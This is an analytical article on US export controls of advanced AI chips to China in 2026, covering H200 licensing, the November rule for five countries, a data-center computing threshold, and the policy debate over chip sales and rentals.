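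If the buyer rents out the chips, the buyer and its cloud customers need BIS's agreement to give the weights of models trained on them to users not named in the application. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from freely publishing the weights of such a model, as Alibaba and Tencent have often done with their models. The rule is also hard to enforce, because a seller in California can't easily tell which chips in Hangzhou trained a particular model.

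### What Nvidia has shipped

BIS expected the policy to add about 100 license applications a year. AsiaOne reports that Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in July 2026, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

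By then, the main obstacle was Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports, which were meant to reduce Chinese companies' dependence on American technology. In August, China let ByteDance and Tencent receive their first H200s. The US licenses reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

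AsiaOne reports that by November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. Hong Kong is convenient for storing them because it is outside the mainland but counts as part of China under US export rules, whereas storing them in Singapore would have meant a presumption of denial.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in licensed sales for the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed price of $27,000 each, that would be about 89,000 H200s, while 600,000 would be worth about $16 billion. Perhaps Nvidia or its distributors still owned most of the stock in Hong Kong, or the estimate was too high.

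When Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had stopped these shipments, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and didn't say whether the stop was permanent.

### Licenses for five more countries

The November 2026 rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

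Because of the exclusion for companies with a US headquarters or parent, Microsoft could equip a data center in Malaysia without a license if the exporter reports the shipments. A Malaysian competitor would need a license. A Japanese bank's office in Singapore would also need one, even though the seller could ship the same chips to the bank in Tokyo without a license.

The exclusion covers only the requirement for these five countries. If Microsoft's Malaysian data center supplied a Chinese company with enough computing power, the new data center control would still apply.

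### Data centers that serve Chinese companies

Under section 744.24, a seller needs a license if it knows its chips will go into a data center that supplies more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The data center's owner or operator needs a license if it switches installed chips to this use. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

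| Chip | TPP | Most chips that stay within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| MI325X | 20,919 | 573 |
| Blackwell (GB200 NVL72) | 40,000 | 300 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300 NVL72) | 60,000 | 200 |

For H100s, that means 94 ordinary eight-chip servers. Two GB300 racks stay under the threshold, and a third exceeds it.

According to Morrison Foerster, the control covers 3A090 (except high-bandwidth memory), 4A090, the related .z paragraphs, and associated software and technology. It therefore applies to both lower-tier and upper-tier chips.

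#### How much computing the threshold allows

A Chinese company with 757 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 model in about five months. DeepSeek reported that the training took 2.788 million hours of H800 time, and the H800 has the same TPP as the H100. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, so by late 2026 a model like it would be far behind the best ones. Training a current frontier model on the same chips would take much longer.

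TPP measures speed, so the threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. Renting 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds it, and renting 750 for three years doesn't.

How the threshold applies to several customers is less clear. Morrison Foerster describes it as applying to all the computing that a data center, or a group of linked ones, provides to such companies. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to computing power supplied to "an entity". If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building, the operator needs a license under the first reading but not the second, so a cautious operator would add the two rentals together.

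On either reading, a Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. This would work well for running finished models but be much less useful for training a single large model, which needs fast links between the chips.

#### Recommender systems

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. BIS says in the preamble to the rule that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

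This could matter a great deal to companies such as ByteDance, which runs enormous recommender systems and also trains language models. The same chips can do both jobs, so an operator would have to know which one its customer was running. Suppose a customer uses 2,000 H100s to rank videos and 700 for a chatbot. If the exempt chips don't count toward the threshold, the operator needs no license, but it would need one if the customer moved 58 chips from ranking videos to the chatbot, a change the operator might not notice.

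#### Existing contracts

Data centers that were already above the threshold on November 19, 2026, have until February 17, 2027 (90 days) to get a license. Otherwise they must stop or "face future export restrictions". This wording is unusual because rules normally make it a violation to act without a license. BIS may have chosen it because an operator that simply continues an old contract isn't exporting or transferring anything new.

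Wiley concludes from BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing that data centers were free to rent chips to Chinese companies before November. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Morrison Foerster says the rule also makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier data center projects serving Chinese companies were legal. The old opinions help the data center operators, at least if the operators owned the chips. The headquarters test already applied to chips that belonged to the Chinese customer.

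Congress could give BIS clearer authority over remote access. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in January 2026. The November rule instead relies on BIS's existing authority over the hardware.

### Should the United States sell these chips to China?

Supporters of chip sales to China argue that the revenue funds American companies' research and that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American products. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025, as the government prepared to allow H20 sales again, that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The dependence comes largely from software. A company that has written its code for Nvidia's chips must adapt and retest it before switching to Huawei's, and each new Huawei customer helps pay for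 improvements to Huawei's software.

Nvidia's $2.4 billion in licensed sales matters less than its size suggests, because it equals about 4 percent of the company's total revenue in the same quarter a year earlier. Nvidia can also sell most of its chips elsewhere. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

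The argument that selling chips to China keeps its companies dependent on American suppliers is stronger. Beijing seems to agree, since it is limiting imports to avoid that dependence, but those limits also make the strategy less likely to work. If the Chinese government lets in only enough H200s to cover shortages while Huawei increases production, American sales could help Chinese companies through the transition to domestic chips without keeping them as customers.

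Opponents of sales think the chips add to China's military and AI capacity. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule and said the most advanced American chips were "simply not for sale" to China. The January conditions forbid military use, but a civilian company can train a model that the armed forces later use. BIS gives this kind of risk as a reason for the November rule.

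How much the sales add depends on what China can make without them. The total TPP of 600,000 H200s is about the same as that of 760,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. China's HBM production in 2026, as estimated by SemiAnalysis, would be enough for only 250,000 910Cs, although Huawei also had a large stockpile of imported memory. If those figures are roughly right, releasing the chips in Hong Kong would give Chinese companies a lot of computing power that they couldn't soon get at home. Supporters can answer that American companies would keep their lead because the H200 has only about a quarter of a Blackwell Ultra's TPP, but Huawei's CloudMatrix system shows that more chips can partly make up for slower ones.

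Renting chips to Chinese companies may also be safer than selling them, because a US official can order a data center in Malaysia to cut off a customer but can't recover an H200 that is already in Shanghai. This argument counts against BIS's decisions in 2026 to ease its policy on sales in January and restrict rentals in November. But renting has risks too. It gave Chinese companies access to Blackwell chips, which BIS still reviews for sale to them under a presumption of denial, and an operator often can't see what its customers are training.
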